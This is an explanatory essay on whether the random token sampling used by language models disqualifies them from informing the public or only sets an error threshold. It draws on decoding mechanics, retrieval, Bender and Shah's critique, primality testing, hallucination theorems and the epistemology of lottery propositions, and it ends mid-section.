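# Does stochastic generation rule a system out of informing the public, or only set an error threshold?

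## Background: how a language model produces an answer

Stochastic generation produces text by drawing each next piece at random from a probability distribution that a model has computed. Large language models generate text this way. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. People now ask them questions they once would have looked up in a newspaper or taken to a council office. Some critics object that a machine that chooses its words at random should not answer such questions, however accurate it may be. Others reply that newspapers and search engines also make mistakes, and that a system should be judged by its error rate. The dispute depends on which part of the process is random and how that randomness affects the answer.

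### From question to text

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. They limit the vocabulary to four words for simplicity, but a real model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or parts of words, and in English most are close to whole words.

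The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. The network gives each possible token a score. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

Developers train the network by having it predict the next token across billions of words of text and adjusting it to reduce its errors. The network picks up a good deal of factual knowledge this way, because it can complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" more accurately if its settings somehow encode that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Later rounds of training use questions paired with good responses, and human judgements about which of two responses is better. After this training, the likely continuation of a question is an answer. Given "Who wrote The Origin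 of Species?", the network puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in place, on "Darwin".

When someone types a question, the software joins it to the operator's standing instructions, splits the combined text into tokens and runs them through the network. The network produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. The software doesn't look anything up during this process unless the operator has added a search step.

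By design, the system uses randomness only to pick each token. The network itself does arithmetic, and engineers can change how the system picks tokens without changing the network.

### The draw, worked through

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot for the last day to register for a postal vote in her town, and the model's distribution over the answer is 0.6 for 3 May, 0.3 for 10 May and 0.1 for 17 May. (The numbers are invented, and each date counts as a single token.)

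When sampling, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It prints 3 May if the number is below 0.6, 10 May if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and 17 May if it is higher. If the question is asked a thousand times, the three dates appear about 600, 300 and 100 times. The proportions vary more in short runs, and ten answers split exactly six, three and one only about one time in ten. Two residents who ask separately have a 46 per cent chance (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) of getting the same deadline and a 54 per cent chance of getting different ones.

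Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. All thousand askings return 3 May.

Between these lies a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, which in this example amounts to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. In whole per cent, the chances become:

| Setting | 3 May | 10 May | 17 May |
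|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| Temperature 1 (no change) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 94 | 6 | under 1 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The model ranks the dates in the same order at every temperature. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) points out that temperature affects how widely the software explores the distribution but doesn't change the model's knowledge. If the model ranks the wrong date highest, lowering the temperature only makes the software produce that date more often.

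According to *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, developers mostly avoid greedy decoding because it produces generic, repetitive text. Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produces strange sentences instead, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many that the model picks one fairly often. Developers therefore compromise by using a fairly low temperature or sampling only from the most probable tokens.

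Random draws can even reduce error. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work in which a model generates several chains of reasoning for one problem and the software combines their answers, leading to much higher scores on mathematics tests. In the postal-vote example, a majority vote over a thousand draws would return 3 May, the same date as greedy decoding.

The publisher cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026, can return an error.

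### Three things that "probabilistic" runs together

Someone who calls a language model probabilistic may mean that its output varies when the same question is repeated, that the facts are in doubt, or that its answers are sometimes wrong. The postal-vote example can be set up so that each of these occurs without the other two.

Random output can still be consistently correct. Suppose the deadline is 3 May and the model puts all its probability on that day, split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 between "3 May", "May 3" and "the third of May". Sampling then returns different text to different residents, but they all get the right date, and the model's distribution has no uncertainty about the day.

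In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same input even under greedy decoding, although textbook accounts such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describe the outputs as identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the greedy setting, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They then gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8, both of which are true.

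The variation came from rounding. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the totals, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap them. After the team rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the calculations ran more slowly. A separate test batch took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces similar variation to the type and number of processors, and finds that higher-precision arithmetic removes nearly all of it. A publisher who needs every reader to see the same words can therefore arrange it, but greedy decoding alone is not enough.

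Now take uncertainty about the world. Go back to the original distribution over three dates, use greedy decoding on a system that repeats exactly, and let 3 May be correct. Every resident gets the same true answer. Yet 0.4 of the probability lies on other days, and a clerk who could see the distribution would have good reason to ring the council. The resident sees only "3 May". (Whether such numbers deserve to be read as degrees of confidence is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. They also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing, as the three spellings of one date showed.)

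A model can also give a wrong answer consistently. Suppose the council moved the deadline from 10 May to 3 May after developers had collected the training text. The model puts almost all its probability on 10 May, so sampling and greedy decoding both return that date, and everyone who relies on it misses the deadline.

Real failures usually combine errors from random sampling with errors in the model's probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. These answers are hallucinations, plausible but false statements produced by a language model. Greedy decoding would have given a single date instead of three, but nothing in those attempts suggests that date would have been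 right.

Kalai and his co-authors argue that errors arise because training fits a model to the distribution of text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Their argument does not depend on the model generating one word at a time, which they consider no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They define a model's error rate as the probability that an answer sampled from it is an error. In the postal-vote example, where 3 May is correct, the error rate is 0.3 + 0.1, or 40 per cent of answers.

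To see how much error the random draw adds, suppose many questions have the same 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split, and each candidate is right exactly as often as its probability implies. Greedy decoding is then wrong on 40 per cent of answers. Sampling is right only when it draws the correct candidate, which happens 46 per cent of the time, so it is wrong on 54 per cent. The draw therefore adds 14 percentage points of error, and the other 40 remain however the answer is picked. On a single question, sampling can do better than greedy decoding. If the true deadline is 10 May, which has a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding gives every resident the wrong date, while sampling gives the wrong date to 70 per cent of them.

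The gap between greedy decoding and sampling also shrinks as the distribution narrows, and in some tasks it nearly disappears. *EVALOOOP* (2025), a programming test, counts how many rounds of rewriting a model's code can go through before it fails. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Code favours a close match because its strict syntax often leaves only one good next token, so this result is not a good reason to expect the same on open questions about the world.

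### Adding a search step

Many systems that the public uses first fetch documents and then have the model generate an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Jurafsky and Martin give several reasons for doing this. Models often get facts wrong when they answer from training alone, and their training data stops at some date and leaves out an organisation's private records. Fetched documents can supply the missing information, and the system can show the reader the passage the answer draws on.

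Google uses the method for AI Overviews and AI Mode, two generative features of its search engine. According to its guide for website owners, the system retrieves pages through the ordinary search ranking, generates a response from their content, and displays links to supporting pages. The model also produces extra searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

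For the postal vote, the software would search for the council's notice and give the model its text along with the question. The probability of 3 May might then rise from 0.6 to 0.98. The model still draws from a distribution, but only about one resident in fifty would now get a different date. If the search returns last year's notice instead, the model may assign the 0.98 to last year's date. Accuracy now depends much less on what the network absorbed in training and more on which document the search found and whether the generated sentence matches it. An editor can check both of those but can't inspect the network's settings in the same way.

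### Informing the public, and two views of it

Informing the public means making plain statements to many unknown readers who will act on them. A plain statement, such as "the deadline is 3 May", gives no probability or other sign of doubt. Because the publisher doesn't know the readers, it cannot tell which of them already have the council's letter and which will check nothing. A chatbot is not informing the public in this sense when it suggests plots to a novelist or drafts a memo for a lawyer who will check every line.

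If 5,000 residents ask the system and 3 May is the correct date, sampling from the original distribution gives about 2,000 of them a wrong date. Greedy decoding gives everyone the most probable date, so it misinforms none of them in this case but would misinform all 5,000 if that date were wrong.

On the categorical judgement, a system that produces statements this way is unfit to inform the public at any error rate, because the process is designed to produce probable text. On this view, a true answer is no evidence that anyone should rely on the system as a source. Shah and Bender (2022) take a position of this kind in *Situating Search* when they deny that fluent, relevant text makes language models "trustworthy sources of information".

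If the judgement is graded, whether a system is acceptable depends on how often and how badly it errs compared with the newspapers, wire services and search engines that readers would otherwise use. It also depends on what happens after a mistake. The same system could then be acceptable for library opening hours but not for drug doses.

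## Setting out the objection and finding what it depends on

The linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Chirag Shah have made the fullest case for the categorical judgement. In 2021, Donald Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing lists of search results with a language model that would answer questions as an expert would. Shah and Bender replied in 2022 that language models handle only the form of language, which gives nobody a reason to trust them as sources, and that people search for many purposes besides getting one answer. They considered the second objection more important. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they wrote for general readers in *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* that such models "remain unsuitable as sources of knowledge". Shah and Bender (2024) followed with a longer paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems*. In November 2024,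 as OpenAI and Meta brought out search chatbots, Bender (2024) condensed the case into a short post, *Information literacy and chatbots as search*.

### Four claims, with and without the draw

Bender makes four independent claims in the post. She writes that when someone uses a language model in place of a search engine and gets a correct answer, it is correct "just by chance". She adds that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more. She thinks even a machine that reliably gave the right answer would serve readers badly, because they would lose practice in weighing sources. She responds to the point that humans also make mistakes by saying that people are accountable for what they say.

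We can test which of these claims depend on randomness by removing random sampling from the postal-vote chatbot, so that everyone who asks the same question gets the same text. The danger of a mostly right system remains, because it comes from the leftover errors and from readers' trust. It may even grow, because two neighbours who compared answers had a 54 per cent chance of noticing different dates with sampling, but now they will always see the same date, even when it is wrong. The claim about weighing sources doesn't depend on randomness either, and Bender explicitly applies it to chatbots that aren't built on language models. Accountability depends on who publishes the answer and who will correct it. A council that prints the wrong deadline in a leaflet is responsible for the error whether or not its software used random sampling.

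Bender's reason for the remaining claim, the first, is that language models are statistical models of which word forms occur together in text, though the claim itself sounds like one about the random draw. The 2024 paper does mention stochastic generation as a source of text that is both new and false, but a few lines later it warns that users may wrongly expect a temperature of 0 to guarantee accurate answers. Bender and Shah therefore don't think greedy decoding would fix anything, and critics who object to randomness itself need a different argument.

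### The argument from chance

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model picks each token by a random draw.
2. If a process includes a random draw, any correct answer it gives is correct by luck.
3. Nobody should inform the public through a source that is correct only by luck.
4. So nobody should inform the public through a language model.

The first premise is true of most systems in use, although some operators can switch off the random draw. The third is reasonable, since a lucky answer gives a reader no reason to rely on the next one. The second is the problem, because it treats a fact about how a process works as a fact about how its answers relate to the truth.

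A correct answer is right by luck if the process that produced it could easily have given a different answer to the same question, or would have given the same answer had the facts been different. A stopped clock has no random part, but it is right twice a day by luck because it would show the same time at any hour. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday had both problems. Three attempts produced three dates, and nothing suggests that any of them depended on when he was born.

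An editor can test a chatbot for both kinds of luck. Asking one question many times shows how much the answer depends on the random draw, and asking about fifty towns with different deadlines shows whether the answers change with the facts. A system that passes both tests isn't right by luck on that kind of question, even if it draws every token at random.

### A random procedure that people rely on

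An example from computer security is RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. It needs two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits or more. Software finds them by generating large odd numbers at random and testing each one. The usual test, which Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin modified in 1980, also relies on random draws.

To test an odd number n, the software halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number, d, and counts the halvings, s. It then draws a random number a, called the base, between 2 and n − 2, and finds the remainder when a to the power of d is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise the software squares the remainder, again modulo n, up to s − 1 times, and n passes if the result is ever n − 1. If it never is, n is certainly composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. A prime passes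 every round whatever the base, but a composite number can also pass if the software draws a misleading base.

For example, 91 is composite because it is 7 × 13. Here n − 1 is 90, which halves once to 45, so the test needs no squaring. With base 2, 2 to the power of 45 leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91, so the test correctly identifies 91 as composite. With base 9, the test wrongly passes 91. Since 9 cubed is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, every power of 9 cubed leaves a remainder of 1, including 9 to the power of 45. Of the 88 possible bases, 16 wrongly pass 91, so it has an 18 per cent chance of passing one round.

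Mathematicians have proved that any odd composite number passes a round of the test for at most a quarter of the bases. Each round draws a new base at random, so a composite number passes k rounds with probability at most 4^(-k). That is one in 1,024 for k = 5 and less than one in a trillion for k = 20.

This is the chance that a composite number passes, which is different from the chance that a number that has passed is composite. The second chance also depends on how common primes are. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the odds are 354 to 1 that an untested candidate is composite. After it passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is below one in three billion.

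NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* approves the test and sets the number of rounds according to the error probability tolerated. For 1,024-bit primes, it requires four rounds for an error probability of 2 to the power of minus 100, and five for 2 to the power of minus 112. So few rounds are enough because the test is far more likely to detect a typical large composite number than the worst one. If an attacker chooses the number, only the weaker bound of 4 to the power of minus k applies after k rounds. The error rate therefore depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the procedure, and the same is true of a chatbot.

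Programmers could test for primes without choosing bases at random. Miller's original version tries every base up to twice the square of the natural logarithm of n. It is always right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, and Levent Alpöge presented a formal, computer-checked proof of that hypothesis in November 2026. But for a 1,024-bit number it tries about a million bases instead of four or five, so programmers keep the much faster random version. The international standard on prime numbers also distinguishes using randomness from risking error. ISO/IEC (2020) describes some methods as "deterministic" although they use random bits internally, because the word refers only to the output, which is correct with probability one.

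The second premise is therefore false. A primality test does differ from a chatbot in two ways. The test uses its random draw to choose which check to run, while a language model uses it to choose the answer. Mathematicians have also proved a limit on the test's error for every number, and nobody has such a proof for a chatbot's answers about voting deadlines. These are good reasons to trust the test more, but they concern how often each procedure errs and how we know that, which is what a graded judgement is about.

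### An error with no draw

Software can also mislead the public without generating text. In October 2021, Google displayed a paragraph of advice about seizures above its search results. Its software had apparently copied the advice from a University of Utah health page, which listed it under the heading "Do not:". The software dropped the heading and ran the list together as a paragraph, so harmful actions appeared as instructions. Every word came from a trustworthy page, and greedy decoding or a lower temperature would not have prevented the error.

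Copied answers can also vary between readers. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* records that in January 2021, Google gave different answers to "when did people come to america" and "when did humans come to america". The first answer implied that only Europeans counted as people.

Shah and Bender object to these copied answers for much the same reason that they object to chatbots. The search engine presents a passage as the answer by placing it next to the question, and in their view that already makes the passage synthetic media. In her slides *Risks of using "generative AI" for information access* (2024), which also use the seizure example, Bender objects to the move from connecting people with sources to generating "information". Neither this objection nor the one to copied answers depends on the output being drawn at random.

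### Whether the training goal fits the task

Several readers had told Bender that search is also statistics. Her answer is the best argument for the categorical judgement, and it does not rely on randomness. She replies that what matters is how a system's inputs and outputs map to the task. Engineers can train a system to rank documents by relevance and reliability and then use it to do that, which is a decent match. But developers train a language model to produce plausible sequences of words, then use it to continue people's questions with more plausible words and tell those people they are reading answers.

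Shah and Bender gave the reasoning for this in 2022. A model can't learn what is missing from its data, and text alone contains the forms of words but no signal about their meaning. If a true sentence and a false one are equally likely to appear in the kind of text a model learns from, training it to predict text doesn't penalize the false one for being false. The model's output also doesn't mark where the plausible sentence and the true one differ. A good test score doesn't remove the worry, because it shows only that plausibility and truth coincided on the questions in the test, and an editor also has to decide about questions that nobody tested.

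The objection is weakest where it assumes that a plausible answer is true only by accident. Most people who have written about *The Origin of Species* named Darwin because Darwin wrote it. If Alfred Russel Wallace had written it, their books would name Wallace, and so would a model trained on them. The model's answer depends on the fact through a long chain of writers who knew it, so it isn't lucky in the sense above.

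For an obscure birthday, the chain is weak or missing. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises a 2024 proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. "By chance" is therefore a fair description of some correct answers but not others, depending mainly on how well the training text covers the question.

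Bender's first two claims are also hard to reconcile. Someone guessing a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so a system that is right on 95 per cent of open questions can't be right by chance in the ordinary sense. "By chance" has to mean something weaker, that nobody designed the system to be right. But something can serve a purpose reliably without having been designed for it. Archaeologists date timber by tree rings, though trees don't grow rings to record the years. They could do so only after checking rings against wood of known age, and a publisher should be at least as careful with a language model. A poor fit between training goal and task is a good reason to demand evidence of accuracy and to expect errors where the plausible answer differs from the true one, but nobody can work out from it how many errors the evidence will show.

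In 2022, Shah and Bender argued that language models get arithmetic right only when they happen to produce the right strings, and that expecting more was a category error. This part of their argument is hard to maintain now that AI systems prove new theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line.

#### What later training changes

Bender's description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. Once developers train a model on human judgements of its answers, the goal is partly to produce answers that people prefer. This favours true answers if the judges check the facts, but may favour confident ones if they don't.

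Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries were holding trade talks but not how the talks ended. It could answer that they were negotiating and that it doesn't know the outcome. That answer is truthful, but it looks weak beside an invented agreement to cut tariffs by 15 per cent, and Karpowicz notes that people prefer the complete story. Developers can also reward correctness directly where software can check it, for example by running code the model has written. On such tasks the training goal matches the task about as closely as it does in a ranking system. Few of the questions residents ask a council have answers that software can check.

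#### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, the model has the council's notice in front of it and can restate the deadline instead of recalling it. When a question about the deadline follows a notice that gives 3 May, the most plausible continuation is "3 May". The most plausible answer now also agrees with the source, which is why the probability in the earlier example could rise from 0.6 to 0.98.

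Bender rejected this reply for three reasons. The summary is still synthetic text, which can include material from the model's training and leave out something important from the documents. A summary also discourages people from opening the links beside it. And the arrangement still implies to readers that their question has an answer and that a computer can give it. Only the first reason concerns accuracy. Omissions deserve particular attention because a reader can't see what is missing. The 2024 paper is milder than the post. It accepts that showing the source documents reduces the risk somewhat, and it calls for studies of how often users click through to check.

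Karpowicz separates support from truth, since an answer can match its source and still be false, or be true without support from the source. If the search returns last year's notice, a chatbot that restates it faithfully gives a supported but false deadline. If the search returns a neighbouring town's notice and the chatbot gives the right date anyway, the answer is true but unsupported. An editor can check support by comparing the answer with the document, but has to ask the council to check whether the answer is true.

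#### The uses that Shah and Bender allow

Shah and Bender don't reject every use of the technology. In 2022 they accepted that a dialogue agent could help someone find a known item. In their 2024 paper they don't object to using language models to sort documents or reword a query, because the reader still sees the sources. They also describe two promising uses of generated text, although they doubt whether these justify the social and environmental harm. One is finding out how to express something in a programming language, where the user can run the code. The other is recalling a film title from a description, where the user can confirm the title at once with an ordinary search.

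Both of those uses are acceptable because the user can check the result quickly, even though the model still draws its tokens at random. Shah and Bender's own exceptions therefore depend on the task and the reader.

### Two proofs about error

There is also a mathematical argument for the categorical judgement. If every language model must make errors, it might seem that no amount of engineering could make one fit to inform the public. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a version of the premise that every language model must make errors. Their method, diagonalization, can be shown in a small table. We write down each model's answer to each question, then choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on.

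| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong exactly once, on the answer in bold. Xu and colleagues do the same for an endless list of models, including every stage of each model's training, and an endless list of questions. If the truth on each question instead contradicts every model listed so far, then each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. (This version needs more possible answers than yes and no.)

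The proof assumes that each question has one right output and that a model learns only from examples of questions with their answers. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out temperature and other settings. They require only that a language model be a program that always produces some output, so the theorem applies equally to programs that make no random draws. The theorem would therefore count against a ranking system of the kind Bender accepts.

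The proof also uses a truth constructed to make the models fail, and the theorem doesn't show that postal deadlines are like that. One real problem that the paper identifies as beyond current models is listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. Residents won't ask for such a list, which at length 50 would contain more than a quadrillion strings.

Xu and colleagues point out two ways around the theorem. A model can avoid errors by never answering. The theorem for individual models also no longer applies once a system receives information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database, though they leave open how well this works at scale. They still conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids and human control. That may be good advice, but it needs a premise the theorem doesn't provide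 about how often the errors occur and how much harm they do.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They then prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of an error can be as close to zero as anyone likes. The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that is wrong on every question from the twenty-first onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it errs less than once in every million times someone asks it a question.

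The system in the proof is a memoriser that stores every question and answer from its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. The proof requires the training questions to come from the same source as the public's questions, and every training answer to be acceptable.

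The proof also requires an enormous amount of data. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters, and the data required grows in step with such numbers. Suzuki and colleagues assume almost nothing about language so that they can address the earlier theorem on its own terms. They don't suggest that practical systems need this much data, and they note that realistic assumptions would reduce the amount. They also consider only models without a random draw, partly because a system meant to avoid errors may as well return its best answer every time.

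An editor needs to know how often a particular system errs on the questions her readers ask, and neither proof gives that rate. The first shows that errors exist somewhere, and the second shows that better data and methods could make them rare. Suzuki and colleagues argue that engineers already accept rare failures of this kind in data compression, but concede that whether such errors matter can depend on the field. They also treat the right answers as fixed over time. If a council moves its deadline, a system that has memorised a million correct examples of the old date will keep repeating it.

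## Asking whether high probability can justify a plain statement

Suppose an editor measures a system's error rate and finds one false answer in a million. Philosophers have long discussed a case in which a statement that likely to be true still seems improper to make. This case is the best philosophical support for the categorical judgement, because it suggests that a source can lack something important even when it is almost never wrong.

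### A lottery ticket and a newspaper

A woman holds one of a million tickets in a lottery. The organisers have drawn the winner, but she hasn't heard the result. Her ticket has almost certainly lost, yet most philosophers deny that she knows it has, and it would be odd for her to say outright "I lost". Martin Smith's *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* cites studies suggesting that people outside philosophy judge the case the same way.

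Now suppose she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper and hers isn't there. Newspapers sometimes misprint results, but most people would say she now knows she lost. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, make the two cases equally risky. In their newspaper case, the ticket starts with a one in a thousand chance of winning. If the newspaper would also fail to show a winning number one time in a thousand, the chance that she won after all is about one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), the same as in the case where she has only the odds.

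A newspaper score can be more likely to be wrong than the claim that a lottery ticket will lose. In an example from DeRose's *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (1996), a reader sees "Knicks 83, at Bulls 95" in the morning paper and tells a friend that the Bulls won, without adding "probably". Papers occasionally swap two teams' scores, and DeRose thinks this is quite a bit more likely than winning a lottery with one ticket in 20 million.

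A lottery proposition is a statement that is very probable on statistical grounds alone, such as "My ticket lost" when believed only because of the odds. A language model's answer may also be a lottery proposition if the model gives it only because most texts of that kind continue that way. If nobody should present lottery propositions to the public as plain facts, lowering the model's error rate won't justify presenting such answers that way.

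DeRose rules out some explanations of why a lottery ticket holder can't say flatly that she lost, while a newspaper reader can say that the Bulls won. The certainty that somebody will win doesn't explain it, because a ticket holder still can't say she lost if a billionaire gives tickets to a million people and draws from 100 million numbers, which leaves a 99 per cent chance that nobody wins. The prize doesn't explain it either. If one copy of a large phone book has a single letter in different ink, an owner of the book doesn't know that hers isn't that copy, although nobody cares. Nor is the explanation that people think about the odds only in the lottery case, because a reader who has just been discussing how often newspapers err can still answer that the Bulls won.

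### Sensitivity: would the belief have changed with the facts?

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference between relying on the odds and relying on the newspaper by whether the belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If the woman's ticket had won, the odds would have looked the same to her, so she would still have believed that it lost. If she had relied on the newspaper, she would very probably have seen her number in print and changed her mind. DeRose defends much the same explanation. Asking a chatbot about fifty towns with different deadlines, as suggested earlier, tests for sensitivity.

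Courts make a similar distinction. Suppose a bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A court will accept that evidence. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, a court will usually refuse to find against the company, although the chance of a mistake is the same. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the ownership figures would not have changed.

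An editor can see part of this difference in ordinary error rates if she looks at cases where the usual answer is false. Suppose a service tells all million ticket holders "your ticket lost" before the results come out. Only one answer in a million is wrong, but the service is wrong about every winning ticket. The newspaper in the example above has the same average error rate but misses only one winning ticket in a thousand. A chatbot that always gave last year's postal-vote deadline would have the same fault as the service. It might be right for 99 towns in 100 but wrong for every town that had changed its date. The lottery case is therefore partly a warning about averages, and a graded judgement can take account of it by measuring errors in the unusual cases.

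DeRose also imagines a newspaper whose new printing procedure prevents most of the usual mistakes but reverses every score in one copy of each edition. Nobody can tell which of the million or more copies has the reversed scores. He thinks readers who know about the procedure would still say that the Bulls won. Their belief is sensitive, because if the Bulls had lost, almost every copy would have reported it. This newspaper resembles a chatbot that samples its answers, since chance decides which readers get the false version. If DeRose is right, a tiny random chance of a false answer doesn't stop the other readers from knowing the result.

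### Safety: could the belief easily have been false?

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Smith points out that little would have to change for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance to win. The person drawing it might only have had to reach slightly further into the barrel. On this view, the belief that the ticket lost is unsafe however small its chance of winning. A belief based on a newspaper's report of the result is normally safe, because a reporter usually has to make a mistake and an editor has to miss it for the paper to print the wrong result.

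The two tests give different results for DeRose's imaginary newspaper. A reader could easily have picked up the reversed copy from the same pile, so her belief looks unsafe even though it is sensitive. Philosophers haven't settled which property matters more. Michael Pardo has argued that courts should look for safety, while Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their sensitivity-based account and question the value of safety.

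### Normic support: would an error need explaining?

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith proposes a third test, using an example adapted from the philosopher Dana Nelkin. A computer chooses its background colour at random when it starts. One of a million possible values makes the screen red, and all the others make it blue. The owner switches it on and leaves the room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the set-up, walks in and sees a blue screen.

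The owner's belief that the screen is blue is 99.9999 per cent likely to be true. Bruce's is less likely, since people occasionally hallucinate or misjudge colours in strange lighting. Yet Bruce can say "it's blue", while the owner ought to say that it is very likely blue, or go and look. Smith explains the difference by supposing that the screen is actually red. Bruce's mistake would then need an explanation, such as a coloured lamp, but the owner's would not, because red was one of a million equally ordinary outcomes.

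Evidence gives a statement normic support when the statement would normally be true given that evidence, so that an error would call for an explanation. An event can be improbable without calling for one. Rolling 11, 7 and 4 on dice with twelve, ten and six sides has a one in 720 chance, but nobody asks why it happened. Smith argues that a belief needs normic support to be justified, however probable it is. A newspaper gives this support to a lottery result because a misprint would have a cause that someone could look for, but the odds alone don't give it to "my ticket lost", since a win would need no special explanation.

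He prefers his test to sensitivity because good evidence sometimes misleads. Suppose Bob wins a small lottery, but the television announcer hallucinates a different number and reads it out, so Bob believes he lost. His belief isn't sensitive, since he holds it even though it is false, but he has been as reasonable as any other viewer. Enoch and colleagues reply that any kind of evidence can sometimes mislead, whereas statistical evidence fails the sensitivity test even when it is good. They also find it hard to say why some mistakes call for an explanation and others don't.

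A strict rule against lottery propositions might also exclude much of what newspapers print. Hawthorne (2004) observes in *Knowledge and Lotteries* that people deny knowing lottery propositions while claiming to know things that imply them. The puzzle depends on a principle that Speaks (2006) sets out in *The Lottery Paradox*: if I know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, I am in a position to know the second. An editor who knows that the library will open at ten tomorrow should then be able to know that it won't burn down tonight, though her only grounds for that may be statistics about fires.

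Smith answers Hawthorne's example of a sudden heart attack in an apparently healthy person by saying that such an event needs explaining when it happens, whereas a lottery win doesn't. The same answer works for fires. He accepts that some everyday beliefs may rest on odds alone, and thinks people should qualify those with "probably". His account therefore allows most newspaper statements to stand unqualified, but it seems to count against those in DeRose's imaginary newspaper. One copy had to be wrong, so no special explanation is needed when a reader gets it. By the reasoning Smith applies to lottery tickets, the scores in that newspaper lack normic support.

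### The knowledge norm of assertion

Sensitivity, safety and normic support are tests for beliefs, but an editor has to decide what to publish. Timothy Williamson connects the two in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) with the rule that people should assert only what they know. DeRose uses the similar idea that someone who flatly states something presents herself as knowing it. The ticket holder therefore shouldn't say "I lost", while the newspaper reader may say that the Bulls won. The rule doesn't explain why only the newspaper reader knows, so that explanation has to come from one of the other accounts. An editor can apply the rule without deciding whether a language model knows anything, because the publisher, not the model, makes the statement to the public.

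Nelkin (2000), in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, separates the puzzle about knowledge from one about rational belief. In a lottery with a million tickets, it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it won't win, and also to believe that one of them will, but these beliefs can't all be true. A newspaper that printed "this ticket lost" beside every number would contradict its own report that there was a winner. Nelkin concludes that a high statistical probability is never enough on its own to make a belief rational. *Nelkin on the lottery paradox* (2003) objects that she doesn't show that her solution applies beyond lottery-like cases. This objection matters for extending her solution to language models, because only some of their answers resemble lottery propositions.

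### The reply that high probability is enough

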